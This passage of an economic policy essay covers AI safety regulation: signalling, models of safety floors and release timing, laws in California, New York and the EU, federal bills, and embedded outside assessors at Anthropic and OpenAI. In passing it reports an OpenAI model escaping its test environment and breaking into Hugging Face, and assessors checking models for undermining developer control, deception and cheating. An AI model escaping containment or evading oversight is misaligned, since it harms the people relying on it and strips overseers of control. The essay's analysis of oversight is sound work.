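Waste is most likely to be found in capability tests. Anthropic's first policy required full tests every three months. The company found that this schedule made its teams test often instead of testing well, and in October 2024 it extended the interval to six months. Outsiders can easily check whether a company tested on time but not whether the tests were any good, so effort went into testing on time. The laboratory trial on biological risk is harder to call wasteful. It took so long that more powerful models had arrived before it finished, and it did not settle the question. But Anthropic could not have known that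 in advance, and a clear result would have been valuable to everyone.

Reports alone can hardly account for much waste. If 40 employees, each costing $500,000 a year, spent half their time on documents that changed no decision, the waste would be $10 million a year. Delaying a model that would earn $500 million a month by just one month would cost a developer 50 times as much. Serious overspending on visible safety would have to involve such delays, or large research programmes of little use.

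Yet four leading developers have weakened or abandoned the pledge to pause, potentially the most expensive display, while they continue to publish and update documents. If there were too much signalling, one would expect developers to outbid each other with costlier commitments. The evidence for too little safety is much stronger than the evidence for too much display, even allowing for graders who were already worried about AI. Some waste surely exists, as the three-month test schedule suggests, but nobody has shown that it is large. The main case for a legal minimum would therefore have to be that it makes developers safer, because the savings on display may be small.

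## Models of a safety floor for AI developers

In several recent economic models, a legal minimum for AI safety can make systems more or less safe, depending on which firm has to meet it and how strict it is. Most of these models leave out signalling, so they can't show whether a minimum would stop developers from paying to look safe.

### Two firms that build one product

Many AI products pass through two firms. A developer builds a general model, and a specialist adapts it, for example into software that summarises doctors' notes. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari analyse such a pair in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*. The developer moves first and brings the model to a safety level g. The specialist sees g and raises safety to a final level s. Each unit of final safety brings in revenue r, of which the developer gets a share δ, and each firm's cost rises with the square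 of its own contribution:

- The developer earns δrs − c₀g².
- The specialist earns (1 − δ)rs − c₁(s − g)².

Suppose a unit of safety brings in revenue of 4, the firms split it equally and both cost coefficients are 1. The developer earns 2s − g² and the specialist earns 2s − (s − g)². Each extra unit of safety brings each firm 2, and a firm's marginal cost reaches 2 once it has contributed 1. Each firm therefore contributes 1, so final safety is 2 and each firm earns 3.

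Now suppose the law requires the specialist, but not the developer, to reach a safety level of 1.9, which is below the product's current level. The developer no longer needs to contribute anything, because the specialist has to supply all 1.9 units itself, at a cost of 3.61 out of revenue of 3.8. The specialist keeps only 0.19, but it would earn nothing if it left the market. The developer earns 3.8 without spending anything, and safety falls from 2 to 1.9.

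Without the law, the developer would have earned 2 instead of 3 by contributing nothing, because the specialist would still have added only 1 unit.

In this example, any floor between 1.5 and 2 that applies only to the specialist makes the product less safe. Floors just above 1.5 are the worst, reducing safety by almost a quarter. If the floor is below 1.5, the developer does better by contributing its usual unit. In Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?*, Laufer compares the problem to a law that makes restaurants inspect every ingredient but sets no requirements for their suppliers, who may then relax their own checks.

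### Floors on both firms

A stricter floor on the specialist raises safety, but the developer takes all the profit. Floors on both firms can make the product safer and leave both firms better off.

| Floor | Developer contributes | Specialist contributes | Final safety | Developer earns | Specialist earns |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 1.9 on the specialist | 0 | 1.9 | 1.9 | 3.8 | 0.19 |
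| 2.4 on the specialist | 0.21 | 2.19 | 2.4 | 4.76 | 0 |
| 1.2 on the developer | 1.2 | 1 | 2.2 | 2.96 | 3.4 |
| 1.2 on the developer, 2.4 on the specialist | 1.2 | 1.2 | 2.4 | 3.36 | 3.36 |
| 2 on the developer, 4 on the specialist | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Both firms can gain because each pays the full cost of its own safety work but receives only half the revenue from it, so both do too little. They could promise to contribute 1.2 units each instead of 1, but the specialist moves last. Once the developer has contributed 1.2, the specialist earns 3.36 by keeping its promise and 3.4 by adding only 1, so it would break the promise. That would leave the developer with 2.96, less than it earns without an agreement, so the developer never contributes 1.2. With legal floors of 1.2 and 2.4, neither firm can contribute less than it promised. In this example the firms' profits are highest with floors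 of 2 and 4, though a regulator who also cared about harm to outsiders might set them higher.

A floor on the developer doesn't help if it is too low. If the law requires 0.5 from the developer and 1.9 from the specialist, the developer cuts its contribution to 0.5 and final safety is again 1.9. A floor of 0.9 on the developer would be enough to prevent this.

Laufer and colleagues prove that whenever costs are quadratic and the firms would invest in both performance and safety without a law, some floor on the specialist lowers safety. This remains true even if the firms can renegotiate their revenue shares after the law is announced. In their simulations of such bargaining, however, only a narrow range of floors lowered safety, and the reduction was modest. A wider range left both firms better off.

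The main model has only one developer. Laufer and colleagues suggest that competition could reduce the problem, because specialists would prefer a developer that had already done more of the work. But the model also assumes that a unit of safety work is equally useful whichever firm does it. Laufer notes that a medical software company cannot easily find weaknesses it has inherited from the general model. Safety work that moves to the specialist may therefore achieve less than the formula implies.

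Nobody signals in this model, because the specialist can see how safe the developer's AI is and revenue depends on the product's true safety. The model therefore tests safety floors but not the claim about signalling.

The model suggests that a smaller quality gap isn't always an improvement. In Spence's market, a floor on quality narrowed the gap by improving the low types. But suppose a second developer and specialist have safety costs twice those of the first pair, and reach a safety level of only 1 without a law. A floor of 1.9 on specialists would bring both products to 1.9. The firms would have no difference to advertise, but the product that had been safer would be less safe than before.

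### Releasing too early

Developers also choose when to release a model. *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (Qi, 2026) studies two identical developers whose models improve with time, quickly at first and then more slowly. If we read a unit of time as a year, quality in the paper's numerical example is 1 − e^(−t) after t years, which approaches 1. Harm to society is the square of the gap between quality and 1. The first developer to release gets 70% of the market and the second 30%. Both discount future profits at 10% a year.

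A developer with no rival would release after 2.40 years, at a quality of 0.91. If two developers waited that long, each would get half the market, worth 0.36 in today's terms. But either could release a day earlier and take 70%, worth 0.50. Its rival would then have the same reason to release a day before that, and so on. The undercutting stops at about 0.38 years, when quality is only 0.32. At that point, releasing first and taking 70% of the market is worth 0.21, the same as waiting until 2.40 years and taking 30%.

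The best release date for society is 2.64 years, when quality is 0.93. A single developer would release slightly earlier because it would not count the harm to outsiders. A minimum quality of 0.93 achieves the best date, since the developers may not release earlier and would not gain by waiting longer. Each then earns 0.36 instead of 0.21, so both would gain from the law, as developers did in the previous model when well-chosen floors applied to both firms.

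Qi finds that a tax equal to the harm would delay release only to 0.78 years, because developers would still gain from releasing first. A joint promise to wait until 2.40 years would do almost as well as the legal minimum, but only if both developers had to keep it. Otherwise they would ignore it, which fits the history of pledges to pause.

A weak quality standard is riskier than Qi suggests. In Qi's analysis, both developers release at 0.38 years, splitting the market and earning 0.15 each. But either could earn 0.21 by waiting until 2.40 years, so by Qi's own payoffs, one developer should release early and the other should wait. If the law requires a quality of 0.46, which takes 0.62 years to reach, the second developer also releases at 0.62 years, because half the market at that date is worth slightly more than 30% of it at 2.40 years. The first model is better than it would have been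 without the law, but the second is much worse, with a quality of 0.46 instead of 0.91. On Qi's measure of welfare, society would be better off with no standard.

### A compulsory waiting period

Qi also argues that a compulsory waiting period makes models worse. Suppose a developer has to announce that its model is finished and then wait 0.19 years while officials review it. Development stops at the announcement, much as a drug company cannot reformulate a drug during its review. Qi expects developers to announce 0.19 years sooner so that they can still release at 0.38 years. Quality at release would then fall from 0.32 to 0.17.

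This result depends on development stopping at the announcement. If developers could keep improving their models during the review, announcing early would not reduce quality. Qi expects that release would then come 0.19 years later, at a quality of about 0.43. Developers might instead announce early, keep working and release at 0.38 years as before, and the law would then change nothing.

Even if development does stop, the fall in quality does not follow from Qi's payoffs. The wait delays everyone's income by 0.19 years, so it lowers the value of going first and of going second by the same 2%. The first developer therefore announces at 0.38 years, which is when it would have released without the wait. Quality stays at 0.32 and the public gets the model at 0.57 years. A developer that announced at 0.19 years would earn about 0.12, compared with 0.21 if it let its rival go first. Qi's argument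 is more convincing when a rival is exempt from the law, perhaps because it is in another country, since a developer would then have to stop work earlier to release before that rival.

A delay is more useful if the regulator learns something from it. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2025) considers a developer who is more optimistic about its model's safety than the rest of society. Suppose a model is worth $10 to each user and does either $2 or $30 of harm per user to outsiders. Society thinks the two are equally likely and expects $16 of harm, so it would rather the model not be released untested. The developer puts the chance of the worse outcome at only 10% and expects $4.80. Making the developer pay for the actual harm would not stop the release, because the developer expects the bill to be small.

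Guerreiro and colleagues propose that the regulator either approve the AI model at once or require a trial on a limited number of users and then decide on full release based on the results. If a small trial revealed the true level of harm, society could expect to gain $4 per user, minus the cost of the trial. They prove that this policy achieves the best outcome in their model, whereas taxes do not, because the regulator cannot observe the developer's beliefs.

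The developer in their model takes no costly action to show what it believes, so it does not signal. The developers in Qi's main model do not signal either, since quality depends only on time and everyone can work it out. Signalling appears only in an extension, where a developer with a good AI model first publishes a research paper and puts off winning customers. A developer with a worse AI model could not afford to do this. Qi does not add a minimum standard to that version. These models therefore test floors, delays and trials, but they also leave the signalling claim untested.

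### Certificates that only some users understand

*AI as a Credence Good* (Zhang, Li and Bao, 2026) does include spending on visible quality. Buyers often cannot judge the quality of a credence good, such as legal advice, even after using it. Two developers each choose between an unreliable model and a reliable one, which is slower and costs more to build and run. A developer with a reliable model can pay for certification, such as an outside audit. The certificate is always accurate, but only some users understand it. The rest ignore reliability when they choose, though they still benefit if they pick a reliable model.

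As an illustration, suppose there are a million users, and each values fewer errors at $40. The reliable model costs $3 more per user to run, and its slowness costs each user $2. Without certification, 30% of users can recognise a reliable model. Raising this to 50% through certification costs $2 million, and further increases become steadily more expensive. Users also have preferences between the two developers, which let each developer charge $10 above its running costs when their models are equally good. Each developer then earns $5 million, before any cost of building the reliable model.

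If the reliable model costs $4 million to build, one developer builds it, pays $2 million for certification, and sells to 750,000 users at $18. It keeps $5.25 million, slightly more than the $5 million it would earn if both models were unreliable. Its rival sells the unreliable model to the other 250,000 users at $5 and earns $1.25 million. The rival could build a reliable model too, but would then keep only $1 million.

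In this economic model, a ban on unreliable AI models leaves both developers selling equally reliable ones. A certificate then wins no customers from the other developer, so neither pays for one. This quality floor raises total welfare by about $7.4 million, including $2 million saved on certification.

Before the ban, the $2 million spent on certification was useful because, without certification, a developer would have kept only about $3.6 million from the reliable model and would not have built it. The ban makes both models reliable, so certification is no longer needed.

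Certification is a signal that a developer with an unreliable model cannot obtain, so the reliable developer never has to spend extra to prevent imitation. That extra spending caused the waste in Spence's market, where education was the signal. Of the models in this section, this one comes closest to testing the claim about signalling, but it tests only whether a floor ends truthful certification.

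### Standards, liability and better evaluation

Zhang and colleagues compare minimum standards with two other policies. Liability makes the unreliable model more expensive to supply, while public evaluations help more users recognise a reliable one. Both make developers more willing to build reliable models, but they can either increase or reduce certification. If the reliable model costs $4.5 million to build instead of $4 million, neither developer builds it without a policy, so there is no certification for a policy to reduce.

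| Policy | Reliable model costs $4 million to build | Reliable model costs $4.5 million to build |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | One reliable model, $2 million on certification | No reliable model, no certification |
| Minimum standard | Two reliable models, no certification | Two reliable models, no certification |
| Liability that adds $3 per user to the cost of the unreliable model | Two reliable models, no certification | One reliable model, $2.3 million on certification |
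| Evaluations that let 40% of users recognise reliability without certification | Two reliable models, no certification | One reliable model, $2.5 million on certification |

At a building cost of $4.5 million, liability and better evaluation both increase spending on certification, because they make it profitable for one developer to stand out. Society still gains, because most users get a more reliable model. A policy that increases display could therefore be better than no policy, and a fall in display would not by itself show that a policy had worked.

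The minimum standard always ends certification, but it is worthwhile only if the benefit to users from two reliable models exceeds the cost of building both. It easily does when fewer errors are worth $40 to each user. If people use the models only for casual drafting and fewer errors are worth $10 to them, the benefit after slowness and running costs is $5 million, so building two reliable models for $4 million each would lose society $3 million. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend setting standards for particular uses, such as medicine or legal work. They also assume that both developers stay in business. In the illustration, both would lose money under the standard if the building cost were above $5 million, and at least one would probably leave.

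Zhang and colleagues suggest combining policies, for example by reducing liability for developers that pass an audit. Developers might then continue to seek certification even when both models are reliable, because they would want the legal protection whether or not the certificate attracted customers.

The model also has only two levels of quality, so banning the lower one makes the developers identical. Real developers could still differ above the minimum. If a third, more reliable type of AI model were possible, one developer might build it and pay for a certificate to distinguish it from those that only meet the legal minimum, and spending on certification would continue.

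## AI safety laws in California, New York and the European Union

The first laws for the most capable AI systems mostly require developers to publish certain information and follow certain procedures. They leave the level of safety largely to developers, unlike the minimum standards that economists model.

### California's SB 53

California passed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) imposes its heaviest duties on large frontier developers, which train models using more than 10^26 computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million.

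Each of these companies must publish a safety framework for catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. An incident counts only if the model helped someone make a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped its developer's or user's control.

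The framework must describe how the developer approaches ten matters, including danger thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment and the security of model weights, but the law does not prescribe the approach. A developer that saw little need for outside assessors could apparently say so and still comply.

When the developer releases a new model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of the risks from using its models internally, normally every three months. It has 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. Employees who work on these risks can report dangers anonymously within the company, and the law protects them from retaliation.

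The developer must also comply with its own framework. This makes a voluntary promise enforceable, but the Attorney General can seek at most $1 million per violation. In the earlier example of a pause pledge, keeping the promise cost the developer $2 billion, so a fine of that size would hardly affect its decision. The developer may rewrite its framework, provided it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. It could therefore drop an inconvenient promise before releasing the model.

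### New York's RAISE Act

New York came closer to setting a minimum standard. The version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that its legislature passed in June 2025 prohibited developers from releasing a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December but objected that it lacked "adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She had already agreed with the legislature on amendments that removed the prohibition and brought the act into line with California's law, and she signed them in March 2026.

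Hochul's objection had merit, since a developer cannot easily tell in advance what a court would consider unreasonable. But the amendments replaced the vague standard with duties to write, publish and report, rather than with a precise standard.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It covers large frontier developers much as SB 53 does, but gives them 72 hours instead of 15 days to report an incident. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* (2026) gives the maximum penalty as $1 million per violation, while the Governor's office announced in December 2025 that repeat violations could cost up to $3 million. Only the attorney general can enforce the act, and IRMI, an insurance publisher, notes that it gives private citizens no right to sue.

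New York also created an office to oversee the act. The office can make rules, according to Pozza, Scott and White (2026) in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, so it could add detail later without another vote by the legislature.

Illinois has passed a similar law. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. California may go further. According to Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* (2026), the state published recommendations in November 2026, not yet law, for baseline safety standards that it would set itself.

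### The EU AI Act and its code of practice

The European Union's AI Act regulates general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots. The Act's duties for providers of these models began on 2 August 2025, but under its timetable the European Commission could not enforce them until August 2026. Providers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market when the duties began.

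Every provider must document its models for regulators and for firms that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also test these models, assess and mitigate the risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations.

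The Act's mitigation and cybersecurity duties concern how safe a developer is, not just how safe it appears. But the Act does not say how much mitigation is enough or what makes security adequate. A code of practice published in July 2025 supplies some of the detail. Signing it is voluntary, but a provider that doesn't sign has to show compliance in another way.

A developer that signs the code's safety chapter writes a framework, defines which risks it considers acceptable and promises to go ahead with a model only if its risks are acceptable under that definition. It sends the framework and a report on each model to the Commission's AI Office. It must publish summaries only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. Customers and recruits may therefore see little of this work, which would limit its value for the developer's public reputation. The developer may still try to impress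 the AI Office.

Penalties are much larger in the European Union than in the United States. The Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine is €600 million. The Commission can also restrict a model or order its withdrawal from the market. A developer that sets itself lax criteria therefore takes a larger risk in Europe than in California, if the Commission is willing to use these powers.

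### How much of each law concerns safety itself

| Law | Publish or report | Follow a procedure | Achieve a level of safety |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Framework, model reports, confidential risk summaries, incident reports | Follow and review the framework, run an internal reporting channel | No level set by the state |
| RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | Framework, model reports, incident reports | Follow the framework | No level set by the state |
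| EU AI Act and code, duties since August 2025 | Technical documents, training-data summary, framework and model reports to regulators, incident reports | Test models, assess risks, decide on release by written criteria | Mitigated risks and adequate cybersecurity, without a numerical standard |

The minimum standards in California's SB 53 apply almost entirely to what developers signal about safety. The Attorney General can seek a penalty if a company fails to publish or send a required document, makes a false statement, fails to report an incident, or breaks its own framework. Only the last violation directly concerns how a developer handles its models, and the developer chooses the standard it is held to.

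The European rules come closer to setting a minimum standard of quality, but officials will have to decide how strict it is. If the AI Office accepts whatever criteria a developer proposes, the code will work much like SB 53. If it rejects weak criteria and orders changes, the code could raise safety at the least careful companies.

Procedures are harder to classify, because a compulsory test raises quality if engineers fix the problems it reveals, but otherwise only produces another document. The American staffing rules for child care had a similar weakness.

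### What developers published before and after

In Spence's market, a compulsory minimum of education made able workers get more education to stay ahead of less able ones. SB 53 would have this effect on safety frameworks only if it required more than leading developers already did, and it probably did not. The legislature found that publishing a framework was already standard practice among major developers, and that the problem was inconsistent reporting by some companies.

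A longer framework would also be a poor way for a safer company to stand out. Once every large developer must have a framework, the company would do better to choose a different signal that is harder for rivals to copy.

Anthropic publishes Risk Reports at regular intervals, while SB 53 requires public reports only when a developer releases a new or substantially changed model. In a joint letter to the Senate in September, the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) acknowledged that other leading developers had also made new voluntary commitments to openness, but argued that transparency would fall short without binding government standards.

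But Anthropic has also dropped its commitment to pause. *How valuable are weak AI safety regulations?* (Dickens, 2026) offers a possible explanation for such retreats. It calls a duty to publish and follow a framework a minor improvement, but warns that companies may respond by writing weak frameworks to avoid being bound by them. A developer can thus come close to redefining the standard it must meet, which a worker facing a minimum education requirement in Spence's market cannot do.

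Anthropic limited its legal obligations in another way. In December 2025 it published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy SB 53 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document. The company can therefore try promises beyond the legal minimum without risking a fine for each one it breaks, but California probably cannot enforce a promise that appears only in the voluntary policy.

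In an early dispute over SB 53, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged in February 2026 that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing a coding model without safeguards that its own framework required. OpenAI replied that the framework required the safeguards only for models that also had a second capability, long-range autonomy, and that its wording was ambiguous. The dispute gives other developers a reason to write their frameworks more precisely, but also to promise less in them.

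None of this shows what the law changed. Anthropic had loosened its policy twice before SB 53 took effect, and gave reasons other than the law for dropping the pause commitment. Developers also had new reasons to reassure people in 2026, such as an OpenAI model escaping its test environment and breaking into the AI platform Hugging Face. Less than a year of documents from a handful of companies is too little evidence to separate the law's effect from these other influences. Comparing developers just above and just below the $500 million revenue limit would be more informative, but there may be too few of them.

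### Fines for false safety claims

SB 53 also prohibits all frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models, and large ones from making such statements about following their frameworks. It exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, which matters when a developer can sincerely misjudge its own system. The law's penalty clause applies only to large frontier developers, although smaller ones must also obey the ban on misleading statements about risk.

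Janssen and Roy (2019) show in *Regulating Product Communication* that such fines do not always reduce wasteful signalling, even though honest firms may be expected to spend less to be believed. They study two competing firms, each of which knows only its own product's quality. Either firm can pay to claim, truthfully or falsely, that its product is good. Buyers also infer quality from prices.

To illustrate their model, suppose each firm is equally likely to have a good or a bad product. A good one is worth $100 to a buyer and costs $30 to supply, while a bad one is worth $60 and costs $10. Without fines, buyers ignore claims, and a good firm proves its quality by charging $90. A bad firm that copied this price would make $80 on each sale but sell only a quarter of the time, so it would average $20. It can average the same $20 by charging $50, because it then sells whenever its rival is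 good.

Buyers can identify the good firm by its high price, but that price also drives them away. Whenever only one of the two firms is good, buyers choose the bad product, although the good one would create $20 more value. This happens half the time, so the average loss is $10 per buyer.

Now suppose a claim costs a firm $4 per buyer and the fine for a false claim is at least $26 per buyer. Bad firms no longer gain by lying, so good firms can rely on claims instead of a high price. A good firm then charges $50 or less and wins every buyer from a bad rival. Society gains $10 per buyer. It pays an average of $4 for claims, because on average one of the two firms is good.

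A moderate fine can make things worse. Good firms start paying for claims so they can charge less, but bad firms are still tempted to lie, and prices must stay high enough to prevent them from lying. If buyers choose the bad product as often as before, the $4 is wasted. Janssen and Roy call this overdisclosure and find that low fines are always worse than none.

A large fine does not help if claims are expensive to make. At $12 per buyer, claims would cost more than the $10 that society could gain from them, and good firms could not recover the expense. Fines therefore suit cheap claims, such as a statement on a firm's website, better than claims that are convincing only with costly certification.

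Both good and bad firms may oppose the fine. In the illustration, a large fine cuts a good firm's average profit from $15 to $6 per buyer and a bad firm's from $20 to nothing, because competition lowers prices.

By this standard, California's maximum fine of $1 million looks low. If a false claim helped a developer keep a reputation worth $1 billion, the fine would take only a thousandth of what it had gained, even if the fine were certain to be imposed. The developer might lose far more if a lawsuit exposed the lie, and protection for whistleblowers makes exposure more likely. American consumer law may also add some deterrence, since the Federal Trade Commission expects firms to have a reasonable basis for objective claims, as Janssen and Roy note. In the European Union, a developer that gives the European Commission misleading information in response to a request risks a fine of up to 3%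 of its turnover.

The model only partly fits AI. An AI developer's prices probably reveal little about catastrophic risk, so there may be little costly price signalling for a fine to replace. No firm lies in Janssen and Roy's main analysis, because buyers and rivals anticipate the temptation to lie. Some AI developers do seem to make misleading claims about safety, and the analysis leaves out the value of stopping them. A larger fine for false written statements would probably be worth having, since true ones cost developers little.

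### Three bills that would let the government block a model

By early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three serious bills on advanced AI, none of which is law. Hashim, Irwin and Ford report in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) that each bill would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

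| Bill | Who evaluates models | Safety standards | Control over release | Status |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FRONTIER Act | Independent organisations | No binding federal standards | Government can block dangerous models | Revised version of a July bill |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Conditions for a licence | Developer needs approval before release | Introduced in December |
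| SAFE AI Act | Government staff inside the companies | Government sets binding standards | Commerce Secretary can block a model | Discussion draft |

The FRONTIER Act has the most in common with SB 53. The bill's text, *The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026), uses almost the same definition of catastrophic risk. *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (Ripon Advance, 2026) lists frameworks, incident reports and independent audits among the bill's requirements. The July version would have overridden state laws on frontier AI, but the revised version, like the two other bills, would let states keep stronger laws.

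The SAFE AI Act would set the clearest floor on quality, because models would have to meet standards that developers did not write. It would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. The regulator could limit how fast a developer's models gain new capabilities. Representative Sara Jacobs, one of the sponsors, called the bill "a floor – not a ceiling", meaning that states could require more (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

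Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest of the three but criticise its timetable. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once, but most other measures would start only after 18 months, and developers release new models much faster than that.

Officials who can block a model set a minimum standard of quality case by case, which gives developers a strong incentive to look safe to them. Suppose a model would earn $500 million a month and its developer sees a one-in-five chance that officials will delay it by a month. The developer would be willing to spend up to $100 million on extra evidence that removed this risk. The money would be well spent if the extra tests found faults or prevented a mistaken delay, but wasted if officials asked for them only to protect themselves from criticism.

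The US government has blocked models before without such a law. Rep. Lieu's office says the Commerce Department used an export law to shut down two Anthropic models because of their hacking capabilities. Hashim and colleagues say the MONITOR Act would in effect formalize the Trump administration's current approach. A statute with published criteria could reduce wasteful signalling, because developers would know what evidence they need. However, the Bureau of AI warns that the new federal and Californian proposals do not define what would trigger an emergency shutdown.

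According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), an earlier Senate draft would have imposed a duty of care on AI companies and let the government stop unsafe releases. It would also have overridden state AI laws, which was a concession to the industry. A duty of care is a minimum quality standard that courts define after something has gone wrong. It is flexible, but it gives developers as little specific guidance as New York's original ban did.

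### Which developers want a floor

A legal minimum can help companies that already meet it by raising their rivals' costs, as in the earlier example of a minimum quality standard. Critics of safety rules often suspect leading AI developers of lobbying for such rules to gain this advantage.

Some evidence supports the suspicion. Anthropic, which already published a framework, backed SB 53. An analysis for the California Assembly lists two industry groups, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, as opponents, and three others that opposed the bill unless the legislature amended it. In September 2026 Senator Adam Schiff, the sponsor of the MONITOR Act, welcomed the biggest AI companies' requests for regulation. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026), he argued that the law should bind every company.

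Yet SB 53 would do little to help large developers weaken their rivals. Suppose compliance costs $5 million a year whatever the company's size. That is 1% of revenue for a developer just over the $500 million limit and 0.025% for one with revenue of $20 billion. The difference favours large companies, but a cost of 1% of revenue is unlikely to drive anyone out of the market, and companies below the limit escape most of the duties. The July version of the FRONTIER Act also tried to spare small firms. Its supporters said in a statement from the Office of Rep. Obernolte that it tied coverage to large spending on AI research and development.

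Anthropic's own proposal for a federal law fits the theory even less well. A developer that wanted to burden careless rivals would ask for strict standards that it could meet and they could not, but Anthropic's proposal would have put little burden on them. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, describes a leaked draft that would have let outside evaluators certify themselves and given the Commerce Department no power to define a safe model. To block a model, the department would have had to persuade a federal court, which would have decided without deferring to the department or the evaluators.

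The draft would also have overridden state laws such as SB 53 and stopped state courts and legislatures from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Hashim concludes that Anthropic put its business interests above its safety concerns. Zvi Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic feared the government would use such rules against it in particular, which is plausible given its conflicts with the administration. After the criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs said the company would revise the wording on state laws. Anthropic did not oppose all minimum standards, since the draft included useful requirements on company security and on models that escape containment.

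Developers' reactions to the European code also don't closely match how safe they are. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed it, but so did Mistral, which later came last in the Future of Life Institute's ranking. xAI, which also got a failing grade, signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, citing legal uncertainty. Less safe companies may not mind a code that lets them choose their own criteria for acceptable risk. A minimum standard that officials set and measure would be much more expensive for them, so their position on such a law would be better evidence of whether it benefits safer developers at their expense.

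## Outside assessors and how much safety effort they can see

A minimum safety standard works only to the extent that someone can check whether developers comply. Until recently, outsiders mostly tested a finished model shortly before its release and relied on the developer for much of their information. When METR (2026) assessed how well Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 could do AI research, it had access to the model for ten business days. Most of its evidence came from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. Anthropic could also review and edit METR's summary.

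In autumn 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began letting assessors work inside their companies. Both had pledged to work with independent evaluators under a White House accord.

### Assessors inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a team from METR, a nonprofit. Anthropic said it wanted to be publicly accountable but could not publish everything, because some information would help malicious actors or was commercially sensitive. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR employees have company equipment, a workspace and access to internal tools. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, though it can require some redactions.

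Developers can redact much of the evidence in an outside assessor's report. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers move faster. METR could disclose the removal and list the important evidence it could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly how much is missing, but they have to trust METR's judgement of it.

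Even so, METR's access revealed things that the public documents did not. Anthropic's public report in August described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than twofold. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe had been low, but thought the company's models might already have crossed an early-warning threshold.

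OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November, named four assessors.

| Assessor | What it examines at OpenAI | What it publishes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine their developer's control during training, tests and internal use | Two reports, including the questions it could not assess |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error | Its own findings on that run |
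| Transluce | How well OpenAI's internal tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating | Its own findings on those tests |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Some findings, though it works mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

Depending on the assessment, OpenAI may share unreleased models, source code, training data and monitoring records. It can redact confidential information and ask for a delay before publication. The assessors have limited time. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will stay for four months, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project.

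Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes Apollo's terms. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. The limit on employee information keeps rumours out of the reports, but it could also exclude an engineer's remark that nobody ran a particular test, which an assessor might struggle to prove in any other way.

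OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised assessors "employee level" access in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive. Mowshowitz agrees but still welcomes the pilot, because the assessors are credible and OpenAI admitted them voluntarily.

Voluntarily admitting outside assessors is a better signal of safety effort than publishing a framework, because a careless developer has more problems for them to find. But a developer that sets the scope of the assessment can steer assessors away from its weakest work, which makes the signal easier for careless developers to imitate.

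### What is easy to see and what is not

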